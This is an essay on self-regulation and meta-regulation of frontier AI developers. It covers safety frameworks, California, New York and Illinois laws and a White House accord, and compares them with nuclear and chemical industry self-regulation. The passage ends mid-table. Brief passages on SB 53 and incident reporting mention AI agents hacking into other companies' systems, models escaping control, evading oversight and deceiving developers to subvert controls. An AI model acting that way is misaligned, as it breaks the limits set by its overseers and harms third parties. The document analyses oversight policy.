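# Self-regulation, meta-regulation and enforced self-regulation of frontier AI developers

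## What self-regulation, meta-regulation and co-regulation mean

In self-regulation, a firm, or an industry acting together, writes rules for its own conduct and applies them to itself. Governments often build on this practice. In meta-regulation, they induce or oblige firms to write such rules and then oversee how the firms follow them. In enforced self-regulation, they also approve each firm's rules, and breaking those rules becomes a legal offence. In co-regulation, they set goals in legislation and leave industry and others to work out the details under public supervision. Scholars have developed these ideas since the early 1980s, mostly by studying older industries such as mining, nuclear power and finance. The ideas are now relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI systems write much of the safety regime that applies to them.

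### What a safety framework contains

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People worry that these models might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or might automate AI research. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

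METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such documents in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Most are built around capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk without new protections. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. A good framework specifies when they happen and how testers will draw out the model's full ability, since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. Others limit who can use the model and for what. Governance provisions set out who inside or outside the company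 oversees all this, and revision clauses set out how the company may change the document.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a threshold works. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must put security controls on it during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. The higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

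Other companies define their thresholds differently. Meta asks how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same test results could therefore put a model over one company's threshold and under another's. All twelve frameworks contain deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a revision clause, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Whoever writes the rule chooses the baseline and decides whether to include halting conditions.

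### Four questions to ask of any regime

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a way to make sense of the many names for types of regulation. In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), he describes every rule by its regulator, target, command and consequences, and argues that regulation and self-regulation differ only in who the regulator is. He adds that the body that makes a rule usually enforces it too. But when firms write the rules, they are often not the ones who enforce them, so it helps to ask separately who writes the rules, who approves them, who checks compliance and who punishes breaches.

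| Regime | Who writes? | Who approves? | Who checks? | Who punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The firm or its industry body | The same firm or body | The same firm or body, or an auditor it invites | The firm or body itself |
| Meta-regulation | The firm, at government's prompting | Often nobody outside the firm | The firm, while government oversees the process | Government, where the law gives it the power |
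| Enforced self-regulation | The firm | Government | The firm, with government behind it | Government, because a breach is an offence |
| Co-regulation | Industry and others, within goals that legislation sets | Usually a public authority | Industry, a public authority or both | Industry or a public authority, with the law in reserve |

Leaving aside any law that bears on it, OpenAI's framework is voluntary self-regulation. OpenAI wrote the framework, its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and the company is responsible for the evaluations. If OpenAI broke its own rule, it would have to punish itself. However, in their chapter of Drahos's collection *Regulatory Theory* (2017), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair reserve "self-regulation" for an organised group that regulates its members, and use "voluntarism" for a single firm acting alone.

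Under meta-regulation, the firm still writes the rules, but a government has prompted it to. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines the term as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. Coglianese and Mendelson (2010), in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, contrast self-regulation and meta-regulation with the conventional choice between leaving businesses free to follow their own interests and taking away their discretion by threatening sanctions.

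The term "meta-regulation" has been used more loosely than that definition suggests. Peter Grabosky, in another chapter of the Drahos collection, traces it to 1983, when one political scientist applied it to cost–benefit reviews of government regulation and two management scholars applied it to agencies that regulate an industry's self-regulation. Later writers extended it to pressure from almost anyone. Grabosky's own examples include a supermarket buyer who inspects the pesticide records of a winery's grape growers and buys elsewhere if the records are unsatisfactory. This broad sense is useful for describing how firms come under pressure, but it blurs the line between a legal duty and pressure from a customer. The narrower sense is more helpful for frontier AI law. Thomann (2017), in *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science*, draws on Christine Parker and Bronwen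 Morgan for a version in which public authorities oversee the procedures corporations use to set their own rules and monitor their own compliance.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982, and Grabosky counts it as a form of meta-regulation that predates the term. Its distinguishing feature is that the government approves the rules a firm writes for itself, and the firm then answers to the state if it breaks them.

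Co-regulation is the least settled of the terms. The legal scholar Julia Black's *Decentring Regulation* (2001) reports that an Australian government guide used it for several arrangements. Legislation could delegate to an industry the power to write and enforce a code, set minimum standards for the industry to improve on, or set an expectation that the industry would have a code, backed by a reserve power to impose one. For the professions, another Australian guide, the Professional Standards Councils' *Regulatory Structures* (2021), uses the term where legislation gives the professional association a formal role.

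These categories overlap at the edges, and authors give the same arrangement different names, so the answers to the four questions are a better guide to a regime than its label. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a strategy in which the law requires a firm to plan for and manage its risks but lets it choose the methods. The paper says this strategy resembles what others call enforced or mandated self-regulation. A Canadian guide that Black cites says self-regulation is not at all voluntary, because in Canada the term meant the power that governments delegate to professions.

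### Why the firm is regulating itself

Black also sorts self-regulation into four types by its relationship to government. In voluntary self-regulation, the government plays no part, direct or indirect. Coerced self-regulation looks the same from outside, but the industry writes and imposes its rules only because it expects a statute if it does not. In sanctioned self-regulation, the industry writes the rules and the government approves them. In mandated self-regulation, the government requires an industry to make and enforce rules within a framework set by the government.

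Black's types describe self-regulation by industry groups, but they apply fairly easily to a single developer. Sanctioned self-regulation becomes enforced self-regulation when it is applied to one firm and backed by a legal penalty. Mandated self-regulation corresponds to meta-regulation by legal duty.

The answers to all four questions can be the same for a coerced regime and a voluntary one. The two differ in what the firm expects to happen if it stops regulating itself, and some evidence suggests that this expectation affects conduct. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) surveys research on advertising and other sectors and reports that industry bodies enforced their standards aggressively only where they saw a threat of intervention by public agencies. If the same holds for AI, a framework that a developer published to prevent legislation could weaken when legislation becomes less likely, even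 if its text stays the same.

### Rules about means and rules about ends

Rules also differ in what they require. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, was asked to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" safety rules in hazardous industries. Its report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, drops both labels as ambiguous. The chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* instead classifies rules in two ways. A rule can require a means, which is an action, or an end, which is a result to reach or avoid. It can also address the micro level, which is a single component of a larger problem or a single pathway to it, or the macro level, which is the larger problem itself.

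| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a ventilation system | Keep a contaminant in workplace air below a set concentration |
| **Macro** | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The examples in the upper row come from Coglianese's essay on the components of regulation, and those in the lower row from Coglianese's slides on the committee's report. An inspector can check the ventilation system by looking at it. The rule against recognised hazards leaves the employer far more freedom, but a regulator may not learn of a breach until someone gets hurt. The safety management programme falls between the two. The employer chooses the methods and the inspector can read the plan, but the plan may not describe what happens on the factory floor.

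Laws that require developers to write safety frameworks belong in that lower-left cell, management-based regulation. They require a firm to plan for catastrophic risk but do not specify the tests it must run or the level of risk it must stay below. The rule that the firm writes in response can belong to a different cell. For example, OpenAI's duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a macro-level end, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The National Academies observe that regulators in older industries tend to combine the planning duty with micro-level rules aimed at specific sources of risk.

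Industry bodies and governments can each use any type of rule. An industry body can impose rigid technical requirements on its members, as Coglianese points out, and a government can ask only for a plan.

### The information argument

The usual case for letting firms write rules starts from their knowledge of the industry. Ogus treats it as an economic problem of delegation, in which a legislature that has decided to regulate an activity should give the job to whoever can gather the information, monitor compliance and enforce the rules at the lowest cost. People in the trade already have the technical knowledge that an outside agency would have to acquire, and firms may be more open with them. The industry also normally bears the administrative costs, whereas taxpayers typically fund an independent agency. The knowledge gap can be wide in hazardous industries because, as the National Academies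 note, the sources of risk may be complex and unknown to the regulator.

Firms also differ, so a single detailed rule will suit some of them badly. Frontier developers, for example, have not agreed on how to express a threshold. METR reports that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions and defends them by saying that understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving". A statute that picked one method in 2025 would have settled the question by law while engineers were still debating it.

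Companies can also change their own rules faster than legislatures can amend formal ones. Ogus counts the savings in delay among the advantages of less formal rules made by industry. Google DeepMind had reached the third version of its framework by December 2025, about two years after the first company published such a document. Few legislatures revise a safety statute that quickly, but a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them.

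The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the firm has the knowledge the regulator lacks. Black argues that no single actor knows enough to solve a complex problem, and that it is a mistake to think industry has the information government needs. Frontier AI fits her description fairly well, because a developer knows far more than any official about how it trained a model but may still not know how dangerous the model is.

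A firm that knows enough to regulate itself may still not do so in good faith. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset", where capture means that a regulator serves the firms it regulates. The evidence Ogus reviews comes mostly from licensed professions. Several studies found that opticians, lawyers and dentists used control over entry to earn more than competition would have allowed, though results for some other professions were less conclusive. A frontier developer could use its knowledge to write a threshold that its next model will not reach, rather than a demanding one. Black notes that Australian and British government guidance of the time advised against self-regulation for matters of high public interest or particularly high risk, and most frontier frameworks deal with catastrophic risk.

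Even a developer that sincerely intends to follow its framework has to get its own staff to follow it. Black gives the example of a dealer in an investment bank, for whom the bank's "self"-regulation comes from other people, namely compliance officers, risk managers and internal auditors. A product team at an AI company that wants to release a model on schedule has much the same relationship with the colleagues who run the evaluations.

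## How existing frontier AI rules fit these types

Frontier developers have signed two voluntary safety agreements, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord of September 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the frameworks that developers write. The European Union has a code of practice, which is a form of co-regulation. Under both agreements and all three state laws, the developer writes its own rules and no government has to approve them. The arrangements differ in who checks that the developer follows its rules and whether anyone can punish it for breaking them.

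### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

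In its framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it had chosen them, and state what it would do when a model reached one. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. This is a strong promise, but the company chooses the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Companies also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could meet that commitment by reporting that no outsider does.

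The commitments meet half of the definition of meta-regulation because two governments asked for these frameworks. They don't meet the other half, oversight, because the text doesn't give either government the job of checking the frameworks or the power to punish a company that ignores its own. The commitments are therefore voluntary self-regulation with government encouragement. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who wrote a report on AI safety ahead of the summit, welcomed them in a statement carried by Tech Monitor, but said they would need "other regulatory measures" alongside them.

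The frameworks that followed did not all contain what the commitments had asked for. METR's comparison showed that some had no capability thresholds and some had no conditions for halting development. A company could honour the commitments without a capability threshold, because they also allow thresholds based on estimated risk. A framework with no halting conditions is harder to reconcile with the promise to stop in the extreme case.

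### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
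2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and no federal supervisor. It also does not set qualifications for auditors or require companies to publish audit results.

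The Seoul text mostly covers what a framework should contain, whereas the accord covers who should check a company's controls. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish a framework, set a threshold or hold back a dangerous model. The company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor assesses whether they work as intended.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they produce standards that apply to all six, the accord could become self-regulation in Gunningham and Sinclair's strict sense of an organised group regulating its members. It would still leave out large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'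 accord*.

The federal government has one other arrangement that is voluntary for developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that provides for a review of some frontier models before release.

### What California requires

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. In the findings of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said that the major developers had already made voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore made reporting a legal duty.

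The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, and has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

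The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. Four concern the release of a model: how the company sets thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before deployment, and how it uses outside assessors. Five others are how it protects model weights, responds to incidents, governs the process internally, updates the framework and draws on outside standards. The last is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that they evade its oversight.

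Once it has a framework, the company has several continuing duties:

- **Review.** It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- **Model reports.** By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.
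- **Internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

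The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems. If such a break-in hurt nobody and did only modest damage, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

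### Why SB 53 is meta-regulation

SB 53 only partly fits enforced self-regulation. A large developer that breaks the framework it wrote for itself faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. But in enforced self-regulation the government also approves a company's rules before they take effect, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve its framework.

A framework must describe the developer's thresholds and safeguards, but SB 53 does not specify which tests are good enough or how low the risk must be. The Attorney General can sue a developer that has no framework or breaks its commitments, but the text offers no obvious basis for suing over a threshold that is too high. Because the law requires developers to regulate themselves and leaves the substance to them, it is a management-based form of meta-regulation.

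SB 53 gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, because a developer breaks the law if it breaks its own published promises. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until outside experts have confirmed that the safeguards work, while another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release such models without consulting outside experts, only the first has broken the law. Publication also gives developers a reason to promise more, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare their promises. A developer can also change its promise, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, it appears able to loosen a threshold and release a model before the public learns of the new rule.

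*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify what they claim. The first half of that description fits the law better than the second, because SB 53 gives state officials no power to inspect a developer or test its models. Officials do receive incident reports and summaries, and the law protects employees who report violations.

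The law also keeps much of the evidence from its first year out of public view. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual figures until 1 January 2027. In November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors still described basic matters as choices for California to make, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

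### New York and Illinois

New York originally went further than California. The first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. It also prohibited deployments that posed such a risk, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Although "unreasonable" is vague, it is a standard of adequacy that a court could have applied to a developer whose own framework permitted the release.

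The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) repealed that version and replaced it with one close to California's. Hochul signed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework provisions cover the same ten topics and contain no "unreasonable risk" test. Small differences in wording could matter. For example, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which might give the state firmer grounds to reject a vague one.

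Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an independent auditor each year begin only in 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois |
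|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | From January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
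| Register with the state | No | Yes, with a new statement at least every two years | Yes, with a new statement every year |

Registration in Illinois resembles a licence because, from 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the agency that receives it does not judge whether the model is safe.

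New York is closer to having a regulator that might judge a framework's quality. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the RAISE Act. It can also make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

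A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit, The Paypers (2026) reports. Review is weaker than approval, because the law's framework provisions do not require a developer to get DIGIT's consent before publishing a framework or releasing a model. But an office with expert reviewers and rule-making power could still press developers to change their frameworks. Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Such a rule would prescribe a particular safeguard, which none of the three laws does now.

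### When "voluntary" is the wrong word

The White House Accord would count as coerced self-regulation, in Black's terms, if the companies signed it only because they expected a statute if they didn't. Some evidence supports that reading. The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing binding rules.

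But the same administration had spent much of the previous year opposing state AI regulation. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message of the signing day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies therefore faced little threat of a federal statute and a more serious one from state law. By September 2026, California already required a framework and Illinois had passed its audit duty, so some of what the companies promised in Washington was already becoming compulsory. The accord is probably better described as voluntary at the federal level, with pressure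 from the states behind it.

California law may also give the accord some legal force that its text lacks. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Skipping the external audit would not break California law, but if a signatory falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its controls against biological threats, the Attorney General could arguably sue.

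The same framework can also be voluntary in one place and compulsory in another. If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, its promises about catastrophic risk are enforceable in California today and will be in New York from January, but no federal statute requires them. The practical difference may be small within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers will deploy the same models there as in the rest of the country. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever the developer is headquartered.

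Some of what developers promise remains voluntary even in California. A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework, and a large company's promises about lesser harms fall outside the legal definition. The Seoul promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model becomes enforceable only if the company writes it into its framework. SB 53 also gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, which could make a framework voluntary again even if its text stayed the same. The table therefore classifies each arrangement by the duties it creates, as they stood in late 2026, and the same document may fall under several rows.

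| Arrangement | Who writes? | Who approves? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed | The company | The company | The company, and outsiders if it invites them | Nobody outside the company | Voluntary self-regulation |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody outside the company | Voluntary self-regulation, with some pressure from state law |
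| California SB 53 | The company, on ten topics set by law | Nobody outside the company | The company, while the state receives reports | The Attorney General, through the courts | Meta-regulation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company, on the same ten topics | Nobody outside the company, though DIGIT reviews frameworks | The company and DIGIT | The state, through civil penalties | Meta-regulation |
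| Illinois SB 315, framework duty from 2028 | The company, on the same ten topics | Nobody outside the company | The company and an independent auditor, while the state receives reports | The Attorney General, through the courts | Meta-regulation |

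## The case for self-regulation when firms share each other's reputation

If the companies that signed the White House Accord agree on common standards, they will be attempting what American nuclear operators have done for more than forty years. After a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, presented the institute as a surprising success.

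Rees took his title from INPO's founding chairman, who said that after the accident "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". An accident at any plant could now hurt the owners of all the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote him and explain that people outside an industry often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so when one firm has an accident, they think worse of every firm. Investors did this after Three Mile Island, when the shares of American electric utilities lost value as a group.

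The best argument for industry self-regulation is that firms share a reputation. When one firm's failure can ruin the others, each has a selfish reason to pay for strict inspections of the others, and their engineers know what to look for. The main obstacle is free riding, because a firm that does nothing for safety still benefits from the industry's good name.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

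INPO's members fund it, but it has its own staff and leadership. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its contact with workers, managers and senior executives. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, inspection teams include staff from other operators, and the industry helps develop the standards, though INPO has the final say. INPO keeps its reports confidential.

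INPO gives each plant a numerical grade. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how, in a closed session at an annual conference, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst. A poor grade therefore embarrasses a chief executive in front of the people whose opinion he or she probably values most. A low grade can also be expensive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account, and the nuclear advocate Jack Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

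If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can take its complaint to the company's board. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close. According to CSIS, after some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and expanded that authority.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

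The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant tested this system in the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988) forwarded that letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and they told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he met privately with the company's two top executives to press the point. After the next inspection, in October 1986, INPO raised the grade by one step.

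On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. It had followed up a tip that night-shift operators were sleeping at the controls and found that this had gone on for at least five months, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* (1987). INPO had therefore raised the plant's grade at about the time the sleeping began, or after it. Its inspectors had identified the bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but they had not got the company to fix it and had apparently missed the sleeping, its most alarming result.

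INPO performed better after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the underlying problems lay at head office and would be slow to change. A private industry body was asking for more than it expected the government to require. The company kept telling the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant, which the NRC did not accept. When Pate asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation, which included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, the company strongly resisted. He had to argue for access because INPO had no legal power to demand it.

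By January 1988 senior management had accepted responsibility and was looking for an outsider to run the company's nuclear business. The episode cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That figure covered changes to the plant, replacement power and a share of a $1.25 million fine, so the shutdown cost far more than the fine. INPO understood the problem early, but only a government order made the company act.

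Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance and give INPO's monitoring and incentives as one of several reasons the nuclear industry managed risk relatively well. But it is hard to tell how much safer INPO made American reactors overall, because nearly every operator joined at once and researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. In 2002, workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. Neither the industry's inspectors nor the government's had prevented it, and SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts that senior NRC officials had put off a shutdown partly to spare the plant's finances.

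### Responsible Care and pollution

Chemical companies also found that they shared a reputation. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

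Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. The codes prescribed practices rather than specific results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they should be, and King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

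King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions data that American factories have had to report to the government since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year.

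That gap is small, and it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The second test had little data because it depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but membership does not seem to have contributed.

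Another difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If firms with intractable pollution joined more often, the programme would look less effective than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for influences on membership that should not affect the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to its own emissions.

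With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they used such influences to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions. The size of the estimate depends on the method, but neither this paper nor an earlier version found that members became cleaner on average. In the earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, most specifications showed no average effect on pollution per employee, and several showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent.

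### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) counted workplace accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced these accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants owned by members, or 69 percent.

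The programme may well have reduced accidents, but by how much is uncertain. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme reduced the estimated benefit to 0.66 accidents. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that the larger estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year, and the benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kinds of firm that joined.

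If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that preventing accidents was profitable for firms but cutting pollution wasn't. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can often prevent accidents just by being attentive. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign a safety report and face their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in question, so a firm gained little by emitting less of them.

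Stock prices support the first half of this explanation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and found that the responsible firm lost about 1 percent of its market value within five days. An accident that killed an employee cost the firm a further 2.6 percent.

Barnett and King also found that an accident at one chemical firm hurt other firms' share prices more after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though its members were not cutting pollution any faster than other firms. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen, because a trade association can try to change what the public believes instead of fixing the problem. A shared reputation gives firms a reason to appear safe, but whether it also gives them a reason to improve safety depends on how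 well outsiders can tell the difference.

### The conditions for success

Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, and Rees later wrote about the chemical industry as well as the nuclear one. King and Lenox drew on Rees to give three reasons why INPO did better: it had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a firm for shirking. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this research, adds impartial checks on compliance. Together with the accident studies, this work suggests six conditions. The following paragraphs explain the judgement on frontier developers in the last column of the table.

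| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical manufacturers | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
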